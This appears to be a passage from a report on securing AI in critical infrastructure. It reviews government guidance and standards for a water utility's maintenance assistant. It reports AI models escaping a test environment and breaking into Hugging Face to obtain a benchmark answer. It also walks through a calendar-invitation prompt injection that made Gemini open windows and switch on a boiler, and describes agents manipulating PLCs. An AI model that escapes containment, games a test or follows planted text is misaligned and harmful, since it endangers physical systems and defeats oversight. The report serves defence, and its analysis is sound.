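The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them and AI may respond too slowly for some industrial processes. When AI changes control logic, the agencies recommend that safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state trigger human intervention. When AI only gives recommendations, staff can put them through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. Logs should identify the AI separately from people and other machines.

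Oversight is harder when most alerts are false. CISA and its partners tell operators to compare false positives with the number of real faults. Suppose a utility has 200 pumps and four will fail next month. A model that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of healthy pumps will produce, on average, 3.6 correct alerts and 9.8 false ones. About 73% of the alerts are false, even though the model correctly clears 95% of healthy pumps. After a few months, staff may start to ignore the alerts.

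### Falling back to ordinary control

The agencies want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. They also want operators to decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must be before they switch, and to include ways to bypass it in their safety and incident procedures. For the alarm model, operators could fall back on the plant's fixed alarms and read messages in the order they arrive.

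Manual control depends on staff having the skills to run equipment without AI, and the agencies warn that people who rely on AI may lose those skills. The utility could test staff by switching the model off for a planned shift every few months, with extra staff present, and recording what goes wrong.

### Zero trust in a plant

On 29 April 2026, CISA published *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, written with the FBI and the US departments of War, Energy and State. Zero trust means that nobody gets access just for being inside the network, and that designers assume an intruder has already got in. The guide describes the barriers that would limit a hijacked AI assistant, though it is not about AI.

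Ordinary zero-trust tools don't fit OT well. Most OT networks have no authentication or encryption, so a controller may accept a command from any machine that can reach it. Many controllers are too old to add such checks, and a check that blocks an operator in an emergency could be dangerous. CISA and its co-authors therefore recommend putting most of the protection around the old equipment:

- Operators should divide the network into segments, and separate the safety systems from the control systems.
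- Remote users should enter only through a jump host, a hardened computer that requires more than a password, and vendors should get access only for limited periods.
- IT and OT should have separate log-in systems, with no trust between them.
- A data diode, a hardware device that passes data in one direction only, can let readings out without letting commands in.
- Emergency accounts should exist, with short lifespans and close auditing.

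With these barriers, a stolen token for the maintenance assistant would not work on the utility's OT systems, and planted text could not get a command through a data diode. Exceptions to the barriers, such as emergency accounts, would be the weak points, so the utility should not keep instructions for those accounts in records that the assistant can search. The physical route through work orders would also remain open.

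### The guidance on AI agents

Six agencies from five countries wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published on 1 May 2026. The guidance is for IT environments and refers readers to the December principles for governing AI in operational technology. It describes five classes of risk and gives an invented example of each.

| Class of risk | What goes wrong | Example |
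|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool in a purchasing agent's workflow and can then approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The system around the agent is insecure | A customer-support agent checks permissions only at start-up, so an attacker can use an approval that should have lapsed |
| Behaviour | The agent does something its owner did not intend | An update agent deletes firewall logs because an insider added that request to a routine one |
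| Structural | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | Agents pass a task back and forth until the system is overloaded, then accept each other's false answers |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace the cause of an action | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment and the scattered logs do not show which one caused it |

A single attack can involve several of these risks. If a planted email made the utility's assistant issue a false work order, the assistant would have misbehaved, but the harm would depend on its privileges, and the utility would face an accountability problem when it tried to explain the order.

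### Identity and privilege

The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and keeping a register of approved agents, so that other systems can refuse any agent not on it. They also recommend giving agents only the privileges their job requires, through credentials that expire when the job is done. Software should check permission at each request, because an earlier approval may no longer be right. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

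These measures work well against a thief with a stolen credential but less well against prompt injection, because a hijacked assistant still has its own valid credential.

The advice to separate agents by role is more useful here. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with strict boundaries between them. The utility's reader could process contractors' emails without access to any tools, and pass only a pump number and a date to an actuator that drafts the order. This design resembles CaMeL and has the same gap, since an email can still supply the wrong pump number.

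The agencies also propose that several agents approve moderate-risk actions, and that several agents and a person approve high-risk ones. But agents that read the same email are not independent. If they run on the same model, wording that misleads one will probably mislead the others. A check against the plant's sensor readings would be better evidence than a second agent's approval.

### Only low-risk tasks

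The May guide's most restrictive advice is to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that nobody should give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is necessary before automating it, since dropping it may be safer.

The utility's assistant does not clearly pass this test. Looking up a part number is low-risk, but creating a work order that isolates a pump is not, and searching the drawings of pumping stations is sensitive even if the assistant only reads them. On a strict reading, the utility would have to limit the assistant to drafting work orders from ordinary repair records.

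The same guide recommends deploying agents in phases, with more access and autonomy as the operator gains confidence, and deploying them cautiously until security practices, evaluations and standards mature. This suggests that the limit is a starting point, but the agencies set no test for when an organisation may move beyond it. An operator that wants to expand an agent's role has to write that test, and could reasonably require a period of logged operation and attacks by outside testers.

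### The Australian follow-up of July 2026

On 24 July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published further advice after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The models were trying to get the solution to a benchmark test. They escaped the test environment partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI hosted. The Directorate stressed that OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, so the test did not reflect normal deployment.

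That reassurance is weaker for models with published weights, because their users can remove the safeguards. The incident also shows why an operator should not rely on software alone to contain an agent, since a capable agent may find a flaw that nobody knew about. This is a good argument for a data diode between the office network and the plant.

In July, the Australian Signals Directorate repeated its advice on minimum permissions, human approval, isolation and logging. It also encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI, described agents as a potentially powerful help to cyber defenders, and advised starting with lower-risk uses before expanding. The advice is substantively the same as in the May guide, but a manager who read only the July page could miss the May recommendation to confine agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

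### A calendar invitation that opened windows

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) is the best demonstration that planted text can move physical objects. It describes attacks on Google's Gemini assistants, which can read a user's calendar and control devices in the home. The attacker only had to send the victim a calendar invitation with instructions planted in its title.

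In Google's Gemini, a central model coordinates several specialised agents, and only the central model can start one. When the user asked about upcoming events, the calendar agent returned the invitation's title with the other entries, which put the planted text in the central model's context. The text instructed the model to wait for the user's next ordinary reply, such as a thank-you. When the user replied, the central model started the agent that controls the home. In separate tests, that agent opened the windows, switched on a boiler and turned on the lights.

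The delay explains why Google's rule did not help. The calendar agent never started the home agent, so the system complied with the rule, but the calendar agent's output influenced the model that was allowed to start the home agent. For the same reason, a utility that separates a reader from an actuator needs to restrict what passes between them.

Nassi and colleagues tested the attacks only on their own accounts and premises. They recorded them on video but did not measure a success rate over many attempts. The invitation had to reach the user's calendar, which depends on the user's settings, and the user had to ask about events and then reply. The researchers reported the attack to Google on 22 February 2025. Before they published, Google introduced new defences, including more confirmation requests for sensitive actions and better detection of planted text. Google's statement called the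 techniques theoretical, although the researchers had shown them working on the live product.

Nassi and colleagues rated ten of their 14 scenarios as high risk or worse, and estimated that a combination of defences would reduce all of them to medium or below. They based the lower ratings on their judgement of how much expertise, computing power and time an attacker would then need, and did not attack a system with all the defences in place.

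### Tests with industrial controllers

*PLCBench* (2026) tests AI agents in conditions closer to those of a real plant. It examines whether agents with access to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a computer that runs equipment such as a pump or a conveyor, can cause a lasting physical effect. The controller is connected to a model of an industrial process, a set-up called hardware in the loop. The agent works in an isolated environment and receives the controller's address, a description of the process and a goal. The researchers judge the outcome from evidence that the agent cannot see.

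The researchers distinguish between changing a value in the controller and changing the physical process. An agent can confirm the first by reading the value back, but only feedback from the process can show a physical effect. A changed setting may have no such effect, because equipment also has interlocks, mechanical limits and operators who notice changes.

The benchmark does not test prompt injection, because the researchers give the agent its goal directly. The agent also starts with access to the controller, which a utility's network barriers are supposed to prevent. The results are therefore relevant to an attacker who uses an agent after getting into the OT network, but they provide little evidence about whether a planted email could get an office AI assistant into that network.

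### Whether this has happened to a real plant

None of the government guides published in December 2025, April 2026 and May 2026 cites a case of prompt injection disrupting a real plant. CISA and its co-authors do name malware built to attack industrial equipment, including CrashOverride and Trisis, but all of their examples predate ChatGPT.

The lack of a cited case does not prove that no attack has occurred. CISA and its co-authors point out that OT systems often keep few logs, and a false work order could pass for a clerical mistake. The evidence shows only that text from an outsider has made a commercial assistant operate physical devices that its owner had connected to it. A plant that gave an assistant similar control over its equipment would be open to the same kind of attack. Even without such a connection, a plant would still be exposed through its crews, though none of these studies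 tested that route.

### Reasons for going further

The CISA guide lists greater efficiency, better decisions and lower costs as the benefits operators hope for. BP, several security companies and Australian infrastructure organisations contributed to it. Its worked example is a fictional AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs.

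The case for using AI in predictive maintenance is good when the model only reads data. A wrong prediction may lead staff to replace a working part or miss a fault, but the model cannot operate the generator, and staff can compare its forecasts with what later breaks.

Vendors are also building AI into the equipment. The agencies cite models that predict changes in a power grid's frequency, and they expect future devices to help with engineering and change how equipment is controlled. Grid frequency can shift within seconds, so requiring a person to approve each response would make automatic control too slow to be useful. It would be better for engineers to set fixed limits in advance and for a conventional controller to enforce them whatever the model recommends.

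Speed is a weaker argument for letting a language-model agent control work orders. If a crew takes an hour to reach a pump, a planner's two-minute check adds little delay. The argument is stronger during a storm, when hundreds of messages arrive and repairs compete for a few crews. But staff would then have the least time to notice a false order, and isolating the wrong pump could do the most damage. The utility could let the agent sort the messages and leave dispatching to people.

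Cyber defence is the hardest case, because an attacker using agents may move faster than people can respond. An agent that disconnects an infected office computer could save the rest of the network, and a mistake would probably only inconvenience an employee. In the plant, the same action could stop a process that has to keep running. CISA and its co-authors warn that aggressive isolation of OT can cause safety incidents. They want security teams and operators to agree beforehand which functions can continue without their connections. Until the utility has done that, a defensive agent should be able to act alone on the office network but only raise an alarm in the plant.

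## 2022 to October 2026: ISO/IEC 27001 and the new standard for AI threats

Outside auditors check compliance with ISO/IEC 27001, whereas an operator can follow the joint guidance on industrial systems and AI agents without any outside check. The audit is a large part of the standard's appeal to customers and regulators, and Australia's rules for critical infrastructure have recognised the standard. The current edition came out on 25 October 2022, about six weeks after Willison named prompt injection, and does not mention AI models.

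### How an organisation earns a certificate

The organisation first decides which parts of its business to include. It then names an owner for each risk to its information, estimates how likely and serious the risk is, and decides whether to reduce, avoid, share or accept it. For the risks it will reduce, it chooses controls and compares them with Annex A, a reference list of 93 controls, to check that it has not overlooked anything.

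The organisation records the result in a Statement of Applicability. There it lists the controls it considers necessary, with the reasons for each and whether it is in place, and justifies leaving out any control in the annex. A certification body then examines the documents and how staff work in practice. The certificate lasts three years, and the certification body returns every year.

According to the American National Standards Institute's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*, the 2013 edition called its annex of controls "comprehensive", while the 2022 edition calls it a list of possible controls and lets organisations add others, which they can design themselves or take from any source. The 2022 edition also extended the duty to control outsourced processes to outside products and services, which covers a rented AI assistant. The water utility could therefore have added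 controls against prompt injection in 2022 without waiting for a new standard.

The same freedom allows a utility to earn a certificate without considering AI. It might certify only its billing department, which would leave the maintenance assistant outside the audit. Even if the audit covers the assistant, a Statement of Applicability that omits prompt injection still looks complete, because it accounts for all 93 controls. Writing about the previous edition, SecAware (2022) explains that certification bodies have to confirm that the client has met the mandatory obligations, including the Statement. If the asset inventory includes the assistant but the risk register does not, the auditor can ask why and record a fault, but this depends on the auditor knowing enough about AI to notice.

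### What the annex controls reach

The annex describes each control in a sentence or two, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, gives advice on applying it. The OWASP AI Exchange, a free online guide run under the non-profit OWASP, has compared many of these controls with the needs of AI systems. Its *1. General controls* usually concludes that the ISO control applies but lacks detail on AI. The table applies the most relevant controls to the water utility.

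| Annex control | Hazards | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset inventory (A.5.9) | All four | The assistant, its model version, its access tokens and any tuned weights | A tool that an employee connected without telling anyone |
| Supply chain and cloud services (A.5.21, A.5.23) | Weight theft, compromised models | Contract terms on reporting thefts, sharing logs and changing the model | A backdoor that the supplier doesn't know about |
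| Access restriction and privileged access (A.8.3, A.8.2) | Insecure integrations, prompt injection, weight theft | The records the assistant can open and the tools it can use | A hijacked assistant acting within its permissions |
| Data-leakage prevention (A.8.12) | Prompt injection, weight theft | Bulk exports and files that staff have labelled sensitive | Details that the model has reworded, or a small tuned model copied slowly |
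| Logging and monitoring (A.8.15, A.8.16) | All four | Failed tool requests and unusual traffic | Attacks that resemble normal use |
| Secure coding (A.8.28) | Insecure integrations, prompt injection | The software that checks tool requests and displays answers | The model itself |

The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 added 11 controls to its annex, including ones for cloud services, data-leakage prevention, monitoring and secure coding, so the current annex suits AI better than the old one.

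The OWASP AI Exchange considers the control on privileged access fully adequate for AI, as long as whoever grants the privileges accounts for the possibility that the model will misbehave. A manager can easily miss this condition in an ordinary access review, which checks whether an account needs a permission for its work. The maintenance assistant does need to create work orders, but the manager also has to consider what an outsider could do with that permission.

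OWASP AI Exchange's *2. Input threats* points out that ISO/IEC 27002 gives no details about the patterns of AI attacks to monitor for, and suggests some. When an assistant searches documents, the software should log an identifier and a hash for each passage it puts in the model's context, but not the passage itself. An investigator can then trace a false work order to the document that caused it, without the log becoming another store of sensitive text.

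ISO/IEC 27001 also requires organisations to measure whether their controls work, using methods that give comparable and reproducible results. This is difficult for prompt injection filters, because fixed tests are reproducible but overstate how well the filter works, and the results of adaptive attacks vary between tests. The utility can get more consistent results by testing the software around the model. Staff can submit a forbidden tool request through the assistant's account and confirm that the software refuses it, which it should do every time.

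### One entry in the risk register

ISO/IEC 27001 does not prescribe a layout or scoring scale for a risk register. This entry for the utility's assistant multiplies likelihood by consequence, each rated from 1 to 5.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | An outsider plants instructions in an email, and the assistant creates a false work order or discloses plant records |
| Owner | Maintenance manager |
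| Cause | The model processes emails and the utility's instructions as one sequence, and the supplier has no complete fix |
| Before treatment | Likelihood 4, consequence 5, score 20 |
| Treatment | The assistant can only draft orders. A planner who can see the current state of the plant releases them. The assistant cannot search drawings or alarm codes, send email, load outside images or open web addresses |
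| Annex controls | A.5.9, A.5.23, A.8.2, A.8.3, A.8.12, A.8.15, A.8.16, A.8.28 |
| Added control | Once the assistant has read outside text, software blocks every tool except drafting |
| Evidence | Permission list, log of refused requests, results of quarterly tests |
| After treatment | Likelihood 4, consequence 2, score 8, accepted by the maintenance manager |
| Review | Every six months, and whenever the supplier changes the model or anyone adds a tool |

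The likelihood stays at 4 because the treatment is based on the assumption that some planted emails will succeed. Buying a filter would not justify entering 1, because a filter is weak protection against an attacker who keeps trying. The overall score is lower only because the treatment limits the damage.

It also depends on planners reading the drafts. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends leaving the final step to a person in the target system itself, so that the planner sees the actual work order, not the assistant's summary of it. The system should cancel the approval if the assistant edits the order afterwards. It should also record drafting and release under separate identities, so that any release by the assistant's account sets off an alert. The utility could also test the planners by occasionally adding a wrong draft and cancelling it if someone releases it. If they often miss these drafts,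 a consequence score of 2 is too low.

### What ISO/IEC 27090 covers

The new standard, ISO/IEC 27090, deals with security threats and compromises specific to AI systems. It appeared on 14 October 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), the catalogue entry from Serbia's national standards body. It is for organisations of any size that develop or use AI, and describes the consequences of attacks and how to detect and mitigate them throughout a system's life.

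The information-security consultancy IsecT describes the standard more fully on its page *ISO/IEC 27090*. The standard's main clauses cover how information security applies to AI, the types of compromise, and how mitigations interact with threats and with each other. Its annexes map attacks to the stages of a system's life, describe AI versions of conventional attacks, and discuss federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data.

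The standard covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, with about a page on each. They include three of the hazards that operators face: data or model poisoning, model theft, and prompt injection. The standard also covers evasion, in which an attacker crafts input that a model misjudges, and techniques for extracting information about the training data. IsecT does not list insecure integrations as a threat. They are a weakness that makes attacks worse, so the utility would handle them mainly through the access controls in ISO/IEC 27001.

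ISO sells the text, and the German standards body listed the final draft from €233.60 (DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026)). The public descriptions omit the wording of the mitigations, so an operator has to buy the standard to find out whether its page on prompt injection concentrates on filters or on restricting what a hijacked model can do.

IsecT thinks ISO/IEC 27090 puts a lot of emphasis on detecting attacks, and objects that passive controls can work against attacks nobody has noticed. The rule that the assistant can only draft orders is one such control. IsecT also criticises the standard for largely disregarding accidents, design flaws and insiders. An assessor who used the standard as a complete list of AI risks could overlook an assistant that misreads an honest email.

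### Guidance that nobody can certify

ISO/IEC 27090 dropped the word "guidance" from its title between the drafts and the published version, which could lead buyers to expect requirements. The OWASP AI Exchange, whose founder, Rob van der Veer, was in the working group that wrote the standard, still describes it as guidance. The standard offers only information and advice, and a certification body needs requirements to assess an organisation against. A supplier that claims to be "ISO/IEC 27090 certified" is therefore either confused or misleading its customers.

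The utility can still use ISO/IEC 27090 through ISO/IEC 27001. Its assessors can record which of the listed attacks apply and cite ISO/IEC 27090 as the source of any extra controls. The auditor can then check whether those controls are in place. An auditor cannot fail a utility merely for ignoring the guidance, but can ask why its risk assessment omits an attack that the standard describes.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standard

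ISO describes ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, as the first international standard with requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and processes by which an organisation governs its use of AI. It shares the structure of ISO/IEC 27001, so a company can run the two together, but it covers much more than security, including fairness, transparency and accountability.

Accredited bodies can certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, according to DQS, which sells this service. The OWASP AI Exchange notes that the standard deals with governance and does not go into how to train a model or manage its versions. A supplier could therefore hold a certificate and still sell an assistant that is easy to hijack, so the utility should also ask for prompt injection test results.

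The European standard EN 304 223 is closer to what an operator needs because it sets specific security duties for AI systems. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), contains 13 principles, each divided into provisions. Provisions with the word "shall" are requirements, and those with "should" are recommendations. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard to a UK government code of practice and to guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies.

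The water utility would count as a "System Operator", the standard's term for an organisation that deploys an AI system. Its requirements would include these:

- to give the AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and assess the risk of those permissions
- to keep an inventory of its assets and the connections between them
- to repeat evaluations of any released model it intends to use
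- to log the actions of the system and its users
- to write, test and maintain incident and recovery plans for the system.

Developers must publish hashes of the model components they release and document where public training data came from. They must also tell operators about AI security threats they cannot resolve, and operators must pass this on to users. This last requirement suits prompt injection well, because the assistant's supplier would have to tell the utility that the problem remains, and the utility would have to warn its planners.

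Other provisions are weaker. ETSI mentions indirect prompt injection only in the introduction. Its examples of attacks to consider in threat modelling are data poisoning and two ways of extracting information about training data. Developers must give confidential weights "proportionate protections", but unlike RAND, the standard does not define a level. Operators must keep logs but are only advised to analyse them. The requirement to design systems that withstand attacks is too strong for present language models, though ETSI acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain after an organisation applies its controls.

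European countries had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. Even after adoption, a utility has to follow it only if a law or contract requires it. A companion document explains how to assess conformity, so a buyer can include the standard in a tender. Another European standard, prEN 18282, is meant to support the cyber security requirements of the EU's AI Act. The OWASP AI Exchange expected it in early 2027.

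### Whether four years was too long

Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. IsecT's *AI security standard 27090*, written while the final draft was awaiting publication, calls ISO's process slow and tedious. It says AI risks and controls change daily, but an ISO standard takes three years or more to prepare and agree.

The dates support the complaint. Public comment in Germany closed on 9 July 2025 (DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090* (2025)), four weeks after Microsoft published the EchoLeak flaw and nearly four months before Meta published its Rule of Two. The final draft entered the approval stage on 12 March 2026 (ISS's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026)). National bodies vote yes or no at that stage, which leaves little room for substantive changes. The standard came out seven months later, and in the meantime AI agents had broken into Hugging Face.

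ETSI was quicker, publishing its requirements as a technical specification in April 2025 and as a European standard that December, although it had the British code to build on. The OWASP AI Exchange is even faster because its editors can change a page at any time.

In ISO's defence, IsecT also says that standardising anything in such a fluid field is extremely difficult, and that ISO keeps improving a standard after its first edition, so the best ones become stable, widely accepted platforms. An auditor needs a fixed text that both sides can consult, and a supplier cannot sign a contract to follow a web page that may change next week. Working quickly also leads to mistakes. In October 2026, the OWASP AI Exchange's list of standards gave the number 27090 to both the standard on AI security and a standard on AI privacy.

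The defence is convincing for lasting principles, such as treating outside text as untrusted and limiting a model's permissions, which were sound in 2023 and still are. It is less convincing for advice on particular filters or detection methods, since researchers broke twelve published defences in a single study. Detection advice that the working group settled in early 2026 could already be out of date.

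Formal standards and open guides also draw on each other. According to OWASP AI Exchange's *0. AI Security Overview*, the project contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090, so part of the standard is a fixed and reviewed version of material that was already free. The delay therefore did little harm to utilities whose assessors already read such guides, because ISO/IEC 27001 allowed them to use controls from any source. It did more harm to utilities that waited for an official list. Those utilities should use the open guide alongside ISO/IEC 27090 until ISO revises the standard.

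## June to October 2026: Australian law and the replacement of the Essential Eight

The Australian Signals Directorate's Essential Eight prescribes eight measures, and an assessor checks each one, whereas ISO/IEC 27001 lets an operator choose its own controls. Under rules that took effect in June 2026, operators in nine classes of critical infrastructure have until 2028 to meet the Essential Eight or one of four other named frameworks. In October 2026, the Directorate launched a replacement for the Essential Eight.

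### Maturity levels

The Essential Eight dates from 2017 and grew out of four mandatory controls from 2012, according to iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*. An assessor places an organisation at one of four maturity levels, from zero to three. Level one is meant to defend against attackers who use widely available tools on any easy target, level two against those who spend more time and effort on a particular victim, and level three against those who adapt their methods and depend less on public tools. The weakest of the eight measures sets the overall level, so excellent backups do not make up for poor patching.

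The requirements are specific. At level one, for example, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) requires an automated search for the organisation's assets at least every fortnight, a daily scan of online services for missing patches, and a weekly scan of office software, browsers and email programs. An assessor can check the scanner's records to see whether the utility did this, which takes little judgement.

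The Directorate has also raised the requirements for each level as attackers' methods changed. Organisations complained for years that they appeared to be getting less secure when they were not. Chris Horlyck, head of cyber security resilience at the Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, confirmed to iTnews that this happens. Ratings from different years therefore don't reliably show whether an organisation has improved.

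The Essential Eight is used in critical infrastructure, but the Directorate designed it for internet-connected IT networks. The *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017) explains this and adds that other measures may suit operational technology (OT) better. A water utility at maturity level three could still have poorly protected pump controllers.

### The eight strategies against the four hazards

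The table shows how each strategy applies to the utility's maintenance assistant and to the alarm model on its own server. For weight theft, it covers only weights the utility holds, because none of the eight strategies protects a supplier's data centre.

| Strategy | Prompt injection | Weight theft | Compromised model | Insecure integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only approved programs | No effect, because the assistant is approved | Blocks a thief's own tools on the server | Blocks a separate program that a malicious file installs | Little effect on an approved online service |
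| Patch applications | No effect on the model | Closes known ways in | Fixes known flaws in libraries, but not a backdoor | Fixes known flaws in connectors the utility runs |
| Patch operating systems | No effect | Closes known ways in | Makes it harder for malicious code to take over the server | Little effect |
| Restrict Office macros | No effect, because planted text needs no macro | Closes one way into the office network | No effect | No effect |
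| Harden programs such as browsers | Little effect | Closes some ways in | No effect | Little effect |
| Limit administrator privileges | Limits the damage, if the assistant has such privileges | Reduces the number of people who can copy the file | Limits what malicious code can reach | Limits the damage, if the assistant has such privileges |
| Require more than a password | No effect, because the attacker never logs in | Stops a thief who has only a password | Little effect | Little effect, because a stolen token works without a log-in |
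| Keep backups | Restores altered records, but cannot recall leaked ones | No effect, and each backup is another copy to guard | Restores an earlier version of the model | Restores deleted records |

The Essential Eight protects best against the theft of a weights file, because the thief has to break into a server much as any other intruder would, and least against prompt injection. An attacker could hijack a utility's assistant with one email even if the utility had reached the highest level in all eight strategies.

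Application control decides only whether a program may start, so it cannot stop an approved assistant from following instructions in hostile text. It may also fail to stop malicious code in a pickle file. If the utility has approved Python to run the alarm model, the malicious code may run inside Python without starting a separate program that the control could block.

Limiting privileges is the most useful of the eight strategies, but its wording is narrower than the principle of least privilege because it concerns administrator accounts, which can install software or change other users' access. The assistant doesn't need such an account to create a work order or search plant drawings, so an assessor could find the strategy fully implemented even if the assistant had every permission that makes it dangerous. The utility has to apply least privilege to ordinary permissions on its own initiative.

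### How the law gives a framework force

The Essential Eight is advice, but legislation can make it mandatory. Ministerial rules set out what an operator's critical infrastructure risk management program (CIRMP) must contain, and until 2026 those rules mostly stated principles. The enhanced rules, which commenced on 10 June 2026, are more prescriptive, as Wong, Steenkamp and colleagues (2026) explain in *Australia's Enhanced CIRMP Rules*, written for the law firm Clayton Utz.

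The enhanced rules apply to broadcasting, domain name systems, electricity, the energy market operator, freight infrastructure, freight services, gas, liquid fuel and water. These operators have until 10 June 2028 to follow one of five frameworks:

- ISO/IEC 27001, in its latest edition
- the Essential Eight
- NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0
- the Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2), from the US Department of Energy
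- the Australian Energy Sector Cyber Security Framework (AESCSF), which adapts C2M2 for Australian energy companies.

The rules raise the minimum from level one to level two for frameworks that have maturity levels. According to Mondaq, an operator can also use another framework if it shows that the framework is equivalent to the Essential Eight, C2M2 or AESCSF. A corporation that fails to maintain, update or comply with its program faces a civil penalty of up to $330,000. That is a modest sum for a large electricity company, so reputation and the regulator's attention probably matter more.

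Both ISO/IEC 27001 and the Essential Eight satisfy the rule, but the choice between them matters for AI. Under ISO/IEC 27001, an operator can add controls against prompt injection and have an outside auditor check them. The Essential Eight sets a firmer minimum against ordinary intrusions but contains no advice on AI assistants.

### Whether the rules name AI

AI falls under a separate duty with an earlier deadline. By 10 June 2027, operators must have a process to minimise or eliminate certain cyber risks as far as reasonably practicable. *The enhanced critical infrastructure risk management program*, a snapshot of the rules by the regulator, CISC, lists unpatched systems, unsupported components and legacy systems among these risks. Its labels for sections 8A(2)(c) and 8A(2)(d), "deploying advanced, novel and emerging technology" and "use of advanced, novel and emerging technology", do not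 mention AI.

Wong and colleagues add the words "including AI" in their summary, and describe the two risks as the deployment and the hostile use of such technology. On that reading, section 8A(2)(c) covers the utility's own AI assistant, and section 8A(2)(d) covers criminals who use AI to attack the utility. This is very likely right, because they link the rules to a government action plan that gives AI and quantum computing as examples of emerging technology, and it would be strange for a regulator to accept a program that left out AI, the most obvious example.

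General wording won't go out of date when products change, but it gives operators no list of hazards to work through. A utility could write that it "monitors developments in AI" and claim to have a process, whereas a demanding regulator might expect an inventory of AI systems, a limit on each one's permissions and a plan for failures. It will be unclear how much is enough until the regulator publishes guidance or challenges a program.

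The Federal Register of Legislation lists the *Security of Critical Infrastructure Legislation Amendment (Enhanced Critical Infrastructure Risk Management Program) Rules 2026* as "No longer in force", with an end date of 7 September 2026 and no reason given. The most likely explanation is that Australian law automatically repeals an instrument that only amends another one once it has made its amendments, which remain in the rules it changed. If so, the duties and deadlines still apply, and operators can find them in the consolidated version of the main CIRMP rules.

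### Other duties that affect the assistant

Several of the enhanced rules do not mention AI assistants but could apply to them. The table gives the likely consequences for the water utility, but these are interpretations and the regulator may disagree.

| Duty | Deadline | What it could mean for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Manage the risk of remote access from overseas to business-critical data | June 2027 | The utility finds out where the supplier hosts the assistant and which of the supplier's staff can open plant records |
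| Manage the risk of misused credentials | June 2027 | The utility includes the assistant's access tokens, although the duty is mainly about credentials that people use |
| Segregate critical systems, which must be able to run for three months while other systems are restored | June 2028 | The plant can operate, and planners can dispatch crews, without the assistant |
| Map the supply chain and assess each major vendor | June 2028 | The utility assesses the AI supplier, if it counts as major, and the companies that the supplier depends on |
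| Check the background of critical workers | June 2028 | Nothing, because the check is for people |

The three-month requirement may be the hardest to meet. A utility that relied on the assistant and let its planners' manual skills fade would struggle to comply, even if its pumps and controllers kept running.

The enhanced rules do not cover critical data storage and processing assets, which remain under the older, lighter requirements. Mondaq's comparison also lists designated hospitals, food and grocery companies, payment systems and telecommunications as excluded. This matters for AI because most operators rent models that run in someone else's data centre. An electricity company will have to meet level two on its own network, while the company that stores its prompts and drawings may have to meet only level one. Vendor assessments are meant to compensate for this, but a small operator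 has little leverage over a large cloud company.

### From eight controls to ASD Essentials

On 15 October 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) launched ASD Essentials, a series of guides that it describes as an evolution of the Essential Eight. The *ASD Essentials* announcement lists three chapters. The first covers enterprise IT and updates the Essential Eight. The second covers operational technology (OT), which the Essential Eight never properly served. The third is for organisations that run entirely on online software and platforms.

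Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026) explains that each chapter has the same structure. Principles describe the outcomes an organisation should achieve, actions describe how to achieve them, and domains group business functions and equipment that face similar risks. The organisation chooses its own controls, but the Directorate gives specific examples, such as phishing-resistant log-in methods. Work starts with identity services and the devices that connect a network to the internet, because a weakness there lets an attacker reach everything behind them.

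The new framework has no overall maturity level. According to iTnews, organisations report on each area separately and rate how effective their security is, with evidence such as independent tests and simulated exercises. Information Age calls the results separate maturity ratings. The chapters set out phases of work, but the Directorate told organisations that a phase "describes implementation scope, not how secure the organisation is".

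This approach suits AI better than the old one in at least one respect. Under the Essential Eight, an assessor asks whether the utility has a measure in place, which would reveal little about an injection filter that fails once in a hundred attempts. An effectiveness rating can reflect that failure rate and whether the software around the assistant blocked a forbidden request during a simulated attack.

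Assessors are the weak point. Prins Ralston, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, told Information Age that the question had changed from whether an organisation had ticked the box to whether its security works, and that "someone has to answer it". The government's register has just over 400 assessors, who mostly work for agencies and large businesses. The society represents technology workers and would benefit from more demand for certified skills, but Ralston's point is sound. Few assessors have experience of attacking an AI agent, and an inexperienced one may accept a supplier's test results as evidence.

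### What ASD Essentials offers on AI

None of the three chapters is about AI. The Australian Signals Directorate lists a separate paper, *AI considerations within the Essentials*, among the overview publications, and its launch announcement describes AI as something to consider within an organisation's existing environment. The utility's assistant would therefore come under the enterprise IT chapter, or under the cloud chapter if the utility runs only online services.

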